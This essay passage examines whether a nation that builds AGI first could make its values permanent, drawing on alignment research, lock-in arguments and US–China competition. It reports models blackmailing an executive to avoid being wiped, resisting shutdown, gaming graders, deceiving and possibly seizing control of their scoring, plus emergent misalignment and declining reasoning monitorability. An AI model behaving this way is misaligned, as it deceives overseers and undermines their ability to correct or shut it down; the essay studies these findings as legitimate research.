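Alignment could also fail only partly. Suppose a Cosmist project half succeeded, and its AGI filled the solar system with convincing imitations of dead Russians. No Cosmist would have wanted that, but a historian could still guess where the system had been built. Failed alignment is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a nation would get the AGI it wanted, but a weaker reason to think that the nation's influence would disappear completely.

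Today's models don't look like the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed to him pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. It is reasonable to hold both views, because good behaviour in a system that people can still check is only limited evidence about a system that they can't.

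### Which training carries over to new situations

An AGI would constantly meet situations that its developers never thought to include in training. The best evidence on what happens then comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examines why older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

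The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas, and the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training worked even better on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. This almost eliminated the misbehaviour with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of lookalike dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the lookalikes, rarely resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

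Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score.

These results are a problem for a state that relies on test questions, because a developer that retrains its model until it passes a regulator's question bank is using something close to the method that carried over worst. The model may give the approved answer about Taiwan but show no sign of the doctrine when it designs a tax system. A government that wanted its values to carry over further would do better to explain them, with reasons, in thousands of varied documents and stories. Malofeyev's plan to train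 a "good Russian robot" on scripture and chronicles is closer to this than a ministry's questionnaire, although his chosen authors disagree with one another. Russia's official list of traditional values includes almost no reasons for them.

But all these experiments used Anthropic's own principles. A nationalist constitution might carry over just as well, or it might carry over badly because it conflicts with so much of what a model learned in pretraining.

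In one version of the blackmail test, the model's stated purpose was to serve American interests. Before the extra training on giving advice, it reasoned that blackmail was justified because being wiped would stop it from serving those interests. After the training, it kept the goal but wrote that having this goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it". It decided to accept being wiped because the company's leaders had a right to change direction.

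This is a single pair of transcripts, and the goal came from the scenario, so it is weak evidence about loyalty that developers have trained into the weights. Still, it suggests an awkward choice for a government, because broad ethical training seems to make a model more dependable in new situations but may also make it refuse to do whatever it takes for the nation.

Trained values may also depend on whether a model recognises itself. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, many of them from science fiction. An assistant's patriotism might likewise be tied to the character its laboratory trained, and lapse if an engineer used the same weights under another name to run a power station.

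Seven months later, a colleague, Lindsey (2026), gave a more discouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that good generalisation is possible, but suggests that such generalisation is hard to achieve deliberately. A ministry with a vague list of values would probably struggle more than Anthropic, which has worked on Claude's character for years.

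The ministry might not notice. Lindsey warns that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Officials who checked an AGI's ideology by reading its answers and written reasoning would therefore see less and less of what determined its actions.

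None of these studies tested a system far more capable than its makers. The closest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents developed training methods against faults such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that a training method can work again on a larger model, which is useful if developers train each generation afresh, but not that a single system would keep its values as it became more capable. Anthropic adds that the team did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a project racing to build AGI would do.

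### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually a program or another model that scores each attempt. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that shares the developer's aims will behave the same as one that only pursues high scores, so it is hard to tell which a model has learned to do.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in a single reinforcement learning run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise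 a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version looked much more honest than the earlier one if it had learned that honesty earned marks, and much less honest if it had learned the opposite. The wishes of the company's leaders made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, which is some evidence that the tendency extends beyond coding.

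The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model followed the grader's preference over each of the other three more often than earlier versions did. When two of those three conflicted, such as users and the law, the results changed comparatively little during training.

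These were unfinished versions without safety training, so the finished o3 may not have behaved this way. The trend was also weak on some of the coding tests. Højmark and colleagues still expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy on almost any task.

Suppose a Russian laboratory trains an AGI by scoring its answers for patriotism. The training might make the system patriotic, or it might make it very good at working out what the laboratory wants to read. Either system would pass the values check, but the second would have no patriotism to keep. If liberals took over the ministry and rewrote the marking scheme, it would turn liberal, and if nobody was marking, its behaviour would be unpredictable. A government that expected to control the grader forever might find this good enough, since it resembles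 allegiance. But Højmark and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, such a model might try to seize control of the scoring itself.

Claude's good behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning probably because that run rewarded different things from the o3 run. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so later training reinforced the values they had put in. The o3 run was aimed at capability, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded. A national ideology would likewise have a fair chance of lasting through training that rewarded it. But an AGI project would mostly reward good code, good science and successful negotiations, and on many of those tasks following the state's doctrine would bring no reward.

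### When narrow training spreads

Other experiments suggest that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in almost every area. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began giving toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it was not limited to one country's models. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that GPT-4o behaved this way about 20% of the time on unrelated tasks, up from zero. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans.

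Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of whoever wrote them. One proposed explanation, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that "behave badly in general" is easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than "behave badly only when writing code".

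A state might welcome this, because it suggests that a modest amount of nationalist training could give a model a generally nationalist character. Waight and colleagues' 6,400 scripted articles had a fairly broad effect of this kind on answers to questions about China. But the state can't easily choose which character it gets. A model trained to approve the jailing of dissidents might learn to defend the state, as intended, or it might learn to be cruel to people who can't fight back, and that cruelty would extend to loyal citizens.

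The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the same misaligned model could be harmful on some questions and almost harmless on others. Its harmfulness on a given question was weakly related to how it had answered after pretraining alone, before it was trained as an assistant. The text a model first learned from may therefore still influence it after two later rounds of training. That makes values absorbed from this text seem more durable than those a ministry adds at the end.

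Broad changes don't necessarily last, either. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misbehaviour, even when they came from a different subject. The paper cautions that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek's R1 suggests that some political restrictions can also be removed fairly easily. If a few thousand examples can install an ideology, anyone outside the government who gets hold of the weights may be able to remove it with a few thousand others.

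### Could official falsehoods make a model less honest in general?

Emergent misalignment suggests the hypothesis that if a government trains a model to repeat official falsehoods, the model might learn more generally to say what is convenient instead of what is true. It might then mislead people, including the officials who ordered the training, on other subjects.

Some indirect evidence supports this. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed small amounts of misaligned material into the ordinary training data of a small Qwen model. When 1% of the data was misaligned, the model's score on an honesty test fell by 25%, with no systematic loss of ability. A developer who tested only the model's abilities would have missed the change. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* makes a similar prediction about models trained to deny having preferences, which is also a conjecture.

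*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects censored in China. The models often refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods. But when the researchers asked a model to judge whether its own answers were false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. The training had evidently changed the models' answers much more than their ability to recognise what was true.

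This is far from proof. In Quelle and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek and Kimi readily stated uncontroversial facts and balked mainly at claims that embarrassed the Chinese government. If censorship had affected their answers on every topic, these tests should have shown it, although writing a post about the Olympics is a very mild test of honesty. Context may also protect a model. If training on flawed code does no harm when a teacher asks for the code, training on an official falsehood might do little harm when the model learns it as a legal requirement in one country. A proper experiment would train one copy of a model on a government's true statements and another on its false ones, then compare how often they lie about unrelated things, such as whether they have finished a task.

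Greater capability alone probably won't solve the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, which is whether a model knows the facts, from honesty, which is whether it will state what it knows under pressure to lie. Accuracy rose with the computing power used for training, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). Honesty did not rise with computing power, and no leading model of early 2025 was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. If the pattern continues, an AGI would recognize the falsehoods in its doctrine but might keep repeating them.

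### Would an AGI see through an ideology?

People who doubt that AGI could stay nationalist often argue that a system that intelligent would read everything, notice the contradictions, and discard its makers' propaganda. How strong this argument is depends on what the ideology is based on.

Gumilyov's theory that cosmic energy drives certain peoples to conquer is a factual claim that an AGI could check. It could ask what kind of radiation this is, how it reaches one people but misses the neighbours in the next valley, and whether astronomical records show bursts of it before the great conquests. An AGI good enough at physics and history to be useful would find no such energy and give the theory a very low probability.

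The AGI would also have a practical reason to drop Gumilyov's theory. If it used cosmic energy to forecast wars, its forecasts would be poor, and training that rewarded good forecasts would correct it. Training for competence therefore tends to correct false beliefs, at least those that affect the work. It does much less to correct false statements, since the AGI could plan with accurate history and still praise Gumilyov in public, much as Qwen3 can recognise its own untruths. Its developers could also give up the theory but keep the nationalism, because they may have been drawn to nationalism long before they found a theory to support it.

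Now suppose that the AGI's final goal is for the Russian people to flourish, ahead of every other people. It could learn that nationality is an accident of birth, that Peruvians suffer as much as Russians do, and that Russia's borders have moved many times. These facts don't contradict the goal, because the goal doesn't include a claim that Russians are better. A mother can likewise learn that the boy next door is just as clever as her own child and still put her own child first.

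Reflection could still change what the AGI did. It might work out that wars of conquest leave Russians poorer and fewer, and pursue trade instead. It would also have to decide who counts as Russian, including whether to count Tatars in Kazan, emigrants in Tel Aviv or the emigrants' great-grandchildren. Its nationalism could be almost harmless under a broad definition but murderous under a narrow one. More intelligence would help it see what follows from each definition but wouldn't determine which one it preferred.

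Some philosophers would object that there are moral truths, that the equal worth of all people is one of them, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it. They may be right, but the AGI would also have to act on the discovery, and people regularly do things they know are wrong. The orthogonality thesis can be true even if moral truths exist, so long as a mind can understand them without adopting them as its goals. Designers could instead make an AI's goal whatever people would want after ideal reflection, but the AI would then have that goal because they chose it, not because of its intelligence alone.

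The argument from intelligence also has an implication its supporters don't want. If reflection removed every value that facts can't support, the AGI would lose its concern for human beings along with its patriotism.

Current models give no clear evidence either way. In Bladon and Bent's tests, giving reasons weakened Qwen's national preference, as the argument predicts, but strengthened Gemma's. Mazeika and colleagues found similarity among more capable models, which could mean that the models are converging on something true or only that they were trained on the same websites.

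Most real ideologies mix factual claims with value judgements. The claim that a detention camp in Xinjiang is a vocational training centre is false, and a capable AGI would very likely know that, whatever it told the public. But satellite photographs can't refute the judgement that social order matters more than the detainees' freedom. An AGI trained on Beijing's account of Xinjiang might therefore reject the false claim but keep the value judgement, and defend the camps while recognising that they are detention camps.

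## Could the country that builds AGI first make its values permanent?

Every ruling ideology so far has depended on people who grow old, die and leave power to others. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for about 25 years, and his successor denounced him within three years of his death. An AGI that kept its makers' values could remove this source of change. But a country could make its values permanent everywhere only if it also got far ahead of its rivals and stayed there.

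### How values could stop changing

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how this might work. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises their argument and adds to it.

MacAskill imagines a government that already dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution forever. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. The AGI might then run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot could follow the constitution, consult the AGI about doubtful cases, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.

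Human institutions drift because each generation reads the founders' words differently. An AGI's values are in its weights, which a computer can copy exactly. The government would keep copies in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The AGIs doing the daily work would keep learning and might change, so the government would occasionally reload the original AGI and have it check the others. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant.

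A ruler could use similar technology to extend his rule beyond his death. If Stalin had been able to train an AGI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and no successor would have denounced him. Later generations might not object either. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AIs, whose designers could choose their preferences. If these AIs were designed never to rebel, a dictator would not need to spy on them.

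The rulers would not need all this technology from the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone was able to make a regime permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues also use "lock-in" more loosely than most people would, to mean that the range of ways something could turn out has become much smaller. By this definition, a world led by China could be locked in even if it rewrote its laws many times, as long as it would never become what a world led by the United States would have become.

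This mechanism only works if the government has solved alignment, which it may not do. If the original AGI had misunderstood the constitution, its copies would preserve the mistake and the checks would enforce it. Copying the AGI exactly also wouldn't settle questions that its makers never considered. For example, if a constitution written in 2030 guaranteed every citizen a vote, the AGI might have to decide whether a citizen who had copied himself a million times got a million votes. Either answer would change the country, so storing values exactly doesn't guarantee that society stays the same.

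The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one country's values could last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may be right, but a bad government could still harm people for hundreds of millions of years before then.

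### Which steps need a decisive strategic advantage

A government could take most of these steps without being much stronger than its rivals.

| Step | What it requires | Does it need a decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Store the values exactly | An aligned AGI and secure copies of its weights | No |
| Stop ageing and death from changing who rules | AI rulers, digital copies of people or much longer lives | No |
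| Enforce the values at home | Control of the country's army, police and AI | No |
| Keep foreign powers out | Dominance, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack | Not if defence is easy enough |
| Impose the values on the whole world | The power to overcome every rival, including those with nuclear weapons | Yes |

A country could therefore lock in its values at home while its rivals did the same. The Forethought essay argues that such a standoff could last indefinitely if defence stayed much easier than attack, as it might between star systems. Whoever reached a star first could keep it, so a country's share of power when space settlement began might become permanent. Two governments could also sign a treaty and build robot armies that obey it, provided each could verify what the other's robots would do.

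None of this would make one nation's values universal. A country would need to reach the last step in the table to do that. MacAskill thinks a small lead might be enough to get there, because AI that improves AI could make progress speed up.

If progress accelerates, a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. In a made-up example, two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on), the leader still starts out about 1.4 times as capable, but after 23 months it is about seven times as capable, though the follower is still six months behind.

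Real progress couldn't speed up like this for long, because making chips, adding electricity supply and running experiments all take time. If it slowed soon enough, the follower would catch up. Bostrom and Yampolskiy disagreed about this, and nobody has yet observed the later stage of progress.

### Three ways to win a contest over values

American politicians often talk as if winning the AGI race and spreading American values were the same thing. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) separates three ideas that these politicians tend to mix up. Drexel works at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and wants the United States to win.

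In his first model, breakaway dominance, the country with the best AI becomes so powerful that its values spread by themselves, as British law and language spread with Britain's industrial power. A government that believes this only has to develop AI quickly and can decide what its values are later.

In the second model, encoded values, countries build their values into AI products and compete to get other people to use them. Drexel thinks China has worked at this much harder than the United States, and he considers American companies' statements of principle mostly for show. He suspects that American AI weakens democracy more than it strengthens it, for example through deepfakes and political manipulation.

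Drexel calls the third model "emergent control regimes", meaning rules that rivals negotiate because each has something to gain. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits to the spread and testing of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. Drexel expects that the first country to draft workable rules will gain an advantage, and he thinks America's alliances make it better placed than China to be first.

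Drexel considers all three possible, but he doubts that either country will achieve breakaway dominance, which would take a breakthrough that others couldn't copy. He wrote in June 2026 that even many optimistic researchers were growing sceptical of a sudden takeoff. He also pointed out that Chinese labs usually trail American ones by only months and spend a fraction as much.

### What happened to the internet's values

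Drexel's main cautionary example from history is the internet. American engineers built it with a decentralised design, open protocols and resistance to central control, which he regards as libertarian principles. China then used the same technology for censorship and surveillance by building the Great Firewall, and it now exports these tools to other governments. American companies helped China do this. Drexel therefore doubts that a technology automatically takes on the values of the society that invented it.

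The comparison with the internet is inexact because an AI model can be trained to refuse to write a government's propaganda or a dissident's newsletter, whereas the internet's protocols deliver both. A censor who wanted to use an American model would have to get around that training. This would be hard if the model ran only on a company's servers in the United States, but much easier with an open-weight model, which the censor could retrain.

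China was also able to remake the internet only because it controlled its own territory and no foreign power could stop it. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to stop others from remaking its technology. The internet example is good evidence that values don't spread simply because the technology does, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if one country could overrule all the others.

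### How far the atomic bomb is a guide

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Many people who worked on the American bomb had expected a lasting advantage. Drexel concludes that the monopoly was essential but short, and that clever nuclear diplomacy did more to win the Cold War.

An AGI monopoly could be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but Soviet factories still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole an AGI's weights would have the finished system and would need only enough chips to run it.

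On the other hand, an AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could speed up research on its successor. A four-year lead might then be long enough that no rival could catch up. An AGI could also do things that bombs can't, such as find a rival's secret laboratories, break into its computers or run a country after its government had surrendered. America's leaders had few bombs in the late 1940s and never used them to stop the Soviet programme. A government that had a much more flexible weapon, and feared that its rival was about to get the same one, might use it to stop the rival's programme.

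Nuclear history also shows that an early lead can have lasting effects without a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. But that status didn't preserve anyone's ideology. The Soviet Union collapsed despite having thousands of warheads, because they could deter an invasion but couldn't make its citizens believe in communism. AI that controlled the police, wrote the news and educated children might have kept the Soviet system going.

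### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models shrank in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result, but Bloomberg's estimate also showed the gap narrowing.

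By early December the gap looked much wider. Qi Ruifeng (2026), writing on the Chinese news site ifeng, notes that no Chinese model made the top ten of a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47.

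Part of this change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October to add harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research and more questions that developers can't see in advance. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. But Qi thinks the new index is fairer because it measures the long, difficult work that now matters most. If so, the earlier figures may have made Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they were.

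A gap in points is also a poor measure of how far behind a country is in time. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Qi agrees that American companies are making their models harder to learn from, and he also suspects that AI is now helping American labs improve their own AI.

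China's advantage is the number of companies developing AI there. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it shook American technology stocks in early 2025, and the next serious Chinese competitor may be just as obscure today.

### What the November forecasts change

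AI may be improving faster than usual, which could make a nine-month lead more than a minor one. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines after a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

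In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy almost any definition of AGI.

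If they are right, Drexel's argument from June needs revising. A nine-month lead could cover the whole period between a lab automating its research and its AI surpassing human experts. China might be only months behind at the start of that period and very far behind at the end. A lead of "just months" would therefore no longer be a good reason to rule out dominance.

These forecasts depend heavily on one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why their old model failed is highly preliminary, and their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar warnings from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If they did, no country's values would prevail. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

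A fast takeoff might not preserve the American lead either. Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the recipe for training such an AI, and perhaps its weights. American companies may also give up some of their lead voluntarily. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace but made no specific commitments.

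It is also unclear who would hold the lead. Claude's nearest rivals on the Artificial Analysis index are American and only three points behind. The United States government would have to control at least one of the companies behind these models to gain a decisive strategic advantage for the country, and it has so far managed this only in part. It would then have to disarm or neutralise China and Russia, which both have nuclear weapons and would have reason to act before that happened.

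### Spreading values without a monopoly

A country that never leads the AGI race could still influence the values of much of the world's AI. Drexel worries that the most likely outcome is a world full of cheap Chinese models that win customers from slightly better American ones. Chinese open-weight models are already gaining users abroad. A company in Nairobi or Jakarta can download one and run it on its own computers without asking the Chinese government. If it builds a tutoring service or a government helpline on the model, it also takes on whatever values are in the weights.

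Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A school could keep using the same version of Qwen for decades, even if Beijing changed its policies or Alibaba went bankrupt. In that sense, open-weight models already have the first feature of lock-in, because they store values exactly and don't age.

They lack the other essential feature, enforcement. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, or replace it with a better one. Chinese developers can therefore influence users who accept the defaults, probably most of them, but have no power over a determined government. American companies can also compete by releasing open-weight models. AI Forecast Ledger notes that Amazon released its first, Ergo, in early December 2026.

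The values that spread this way may not be much of an ideology, since the restrictions in Chinese models mainly concern China. A Kenyan student who relied on one might get good help with an essay on Kenyan elections and a misleading answer about Taiwan. That would benefit Beijing, but it would not lead Kenya to adopt one-party rule.

Open weights also make it harder for anyone to dominate, because each capable model a company releases gives its competitors, including those in other countries, a better starting point. A government that wanted a decisive strategic advantage would therefore have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their best models, but it would then lose the influence that comes from publishing them.

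### Is fanaticism the greater danger?

Some people who study long-term risks worry more about fanatics gaining control than about which country leads. They describe ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. By their count, it was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

Fanatics would want to make their values permanent more than most rulers would, because they see no reason to let anyone reconsider their beliefs. Successful alignment would make the problem worse, since an AGI that faithfully served Stalin would be more dangerous than one that ignored him. Even without ruling the world, a fanatical regime might survive indefinitely if it used AI to crush all opposition at home and was too dangerous to invade.

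The same people acknowledge that fanatics start from a weak position. They regard only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and these countries produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Fanatics also tend to quarrel with potential allies and reject useful evidence. Nazi Germany, for example, drove out many of its best physicists. But the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, partly by keeping doctrine out of the relevant physics and partly by stealing secrets.

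One critic replies that confident mainstream ideologies can be just as dangerous, because their supporters mistake them for neutral reason. In 1965–66, anti-communists in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States, which presented itself as the defender of freedom. Defenders of the argument blame fanatical anti-communism, which they say betrayed liberal principles, and add that liberal societies later exposed what had happened. Another critic objects that communists excuse their own atrocities in much the same way.

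The defenders are right that a free press and independent courts help a society recognise its crimes, but in this case recognition took decades and came too late for the victims. A liberal government that locked in its values before recognising its mistakes could make those mistakes permanent.

Others ask who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical. They would rather prevent anyone from holding unaccountable power, whatever their beliefs. This seems the better approach to AGI, because a government doesn't have to be fanatical to want lock-in. MacAskill observes that "not locking in your values might seem morally reckless" to someone who fears that fascists will otherwise take over one day. A sincere democrat could reason this way. Longtermists could too, and someone might cite the vast number of future people to justify almost anything today.

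### A worked example with invented numbers

The table below assigns invented probabilities to the four links in the argument that the first AGI would give one nation's values lasting power. Each percentage is the chance that a link holds if the earlier ones do, and the last column shows how the overall result changes when only that link changes.

| Link | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess | Overall result, from low to high |
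|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | 20% | 40% | 70% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| Channel for values | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Survival of the values | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| Lasting lead | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.2% to 3.8% |

With the middle guesses, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 1%. Doubling any one of the four numbers would double the result, but the lasting lead matters most because informed people disagree about it most. Someone who agreed with Drexel in June might choose 2% for it, and someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly might choose 40%, which would make the result twenty times as large. The channel for values affects the result least, since researchers have already found several ways for values to get into a model.

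Estimating each link separately and then multiplying would be a mistake, because the links affect one another. A very fast takeoff would make a lasting lead more likely and give a government more reason to take over the project. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the fast one, the chance of a national project is 60% and the chance of a lasting lead is 19%. In the slow one, they are 20% and 1%. The averages are still 40% and 10%, and the other two links are unchanged, but the overall chance rises from 1% to 1.4%.

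A fast takeoff would also leave less time to check whether the AGI had kept the country's values. If the chance that those values survive is 20% with a fast takeoff and 40% with a slow one, the overall probability falls back to about 0.9%. The conditions that would help a country win the race could therefore make the winning AGI less likely to share that country's values.

The result also depends on what "lasting power" means. A government that only wanted to make its values permanent within its own borders wouldn't need to dominate the world or build AGI first. If it had a 50% chance of holding its territory indefinitely (another invented figure), the overall chance would be about 5%.

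## Can AGI be designed so that its makers' nationality matters less?

If the first country to build AGI might be able to make its values permanent, it would be safer for AGI to behave much the same whoever built it. Designers could try to achieve this by giving the AGI a goal that no nation wrote, taking its principles from the public, or sharing control of it.

### A goal based on what people would want

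*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes giving a superintelligence a procedure instead of a list of values. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on whatever those wishes had in common. The proposal assumes that someone knows how to choose what a superintelligence will want, and two decades later Yudkowsky warned that nobody knows how to do this.

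His simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Political opinions can contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose a Russian voter supports a war because state television has told him the people across the border want Russia to rescue them. If he knew they didn't, he would oppose the war, and the AI would act on that wish instead of his current opinion. His neighbour might want the territory whatever its inhabitants think. More facts wouldn't change the neighbour's mind, but the inhabitants' wishes would conflict with his, so the AI would have no shared wish to act on.

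Yudkowsky suggested that agreement should depend on how strong and consistent people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, consistent one held by 10%. He also suggested that stopping something should take less agreement than bringing it about. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he adds that the AI should leave alone anything on which people's wishes never converge, such as the best pizza topping. An AGI like this might prevent a nuclear war but would not choose an official language for the world. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point, which humanity could replace if its extrapolated wishes favoured something else.

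### Could enemies agree to use it?

Yudkowsky tested his proposal by imagining al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. They want Islam to conquer the United States, but they also fear that a mistake of their own could ruin Islam's future. He asked what advice he would give them and decided to follow it himself.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" considers what Eliezer Yudkowsky could say to al-Qaeda programmers who were building an AI. They would refuse to give it American values, just as he would refuse to build one around the Qur'an. Yudkowsky concluded that each side would advise the other not to trust its present opinions and to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, since neither could persuade the other to include only its own people. The terrorists could agree to this because they would expect anyone who knew enough to become a Muslim, and an atheist could agree because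 he would expect anyone who knew enough to reject Islam.

Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a figure halfway between the two. But they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. A Chinese official and an American senator might make a similar bargain about values, each confident of being proved right.

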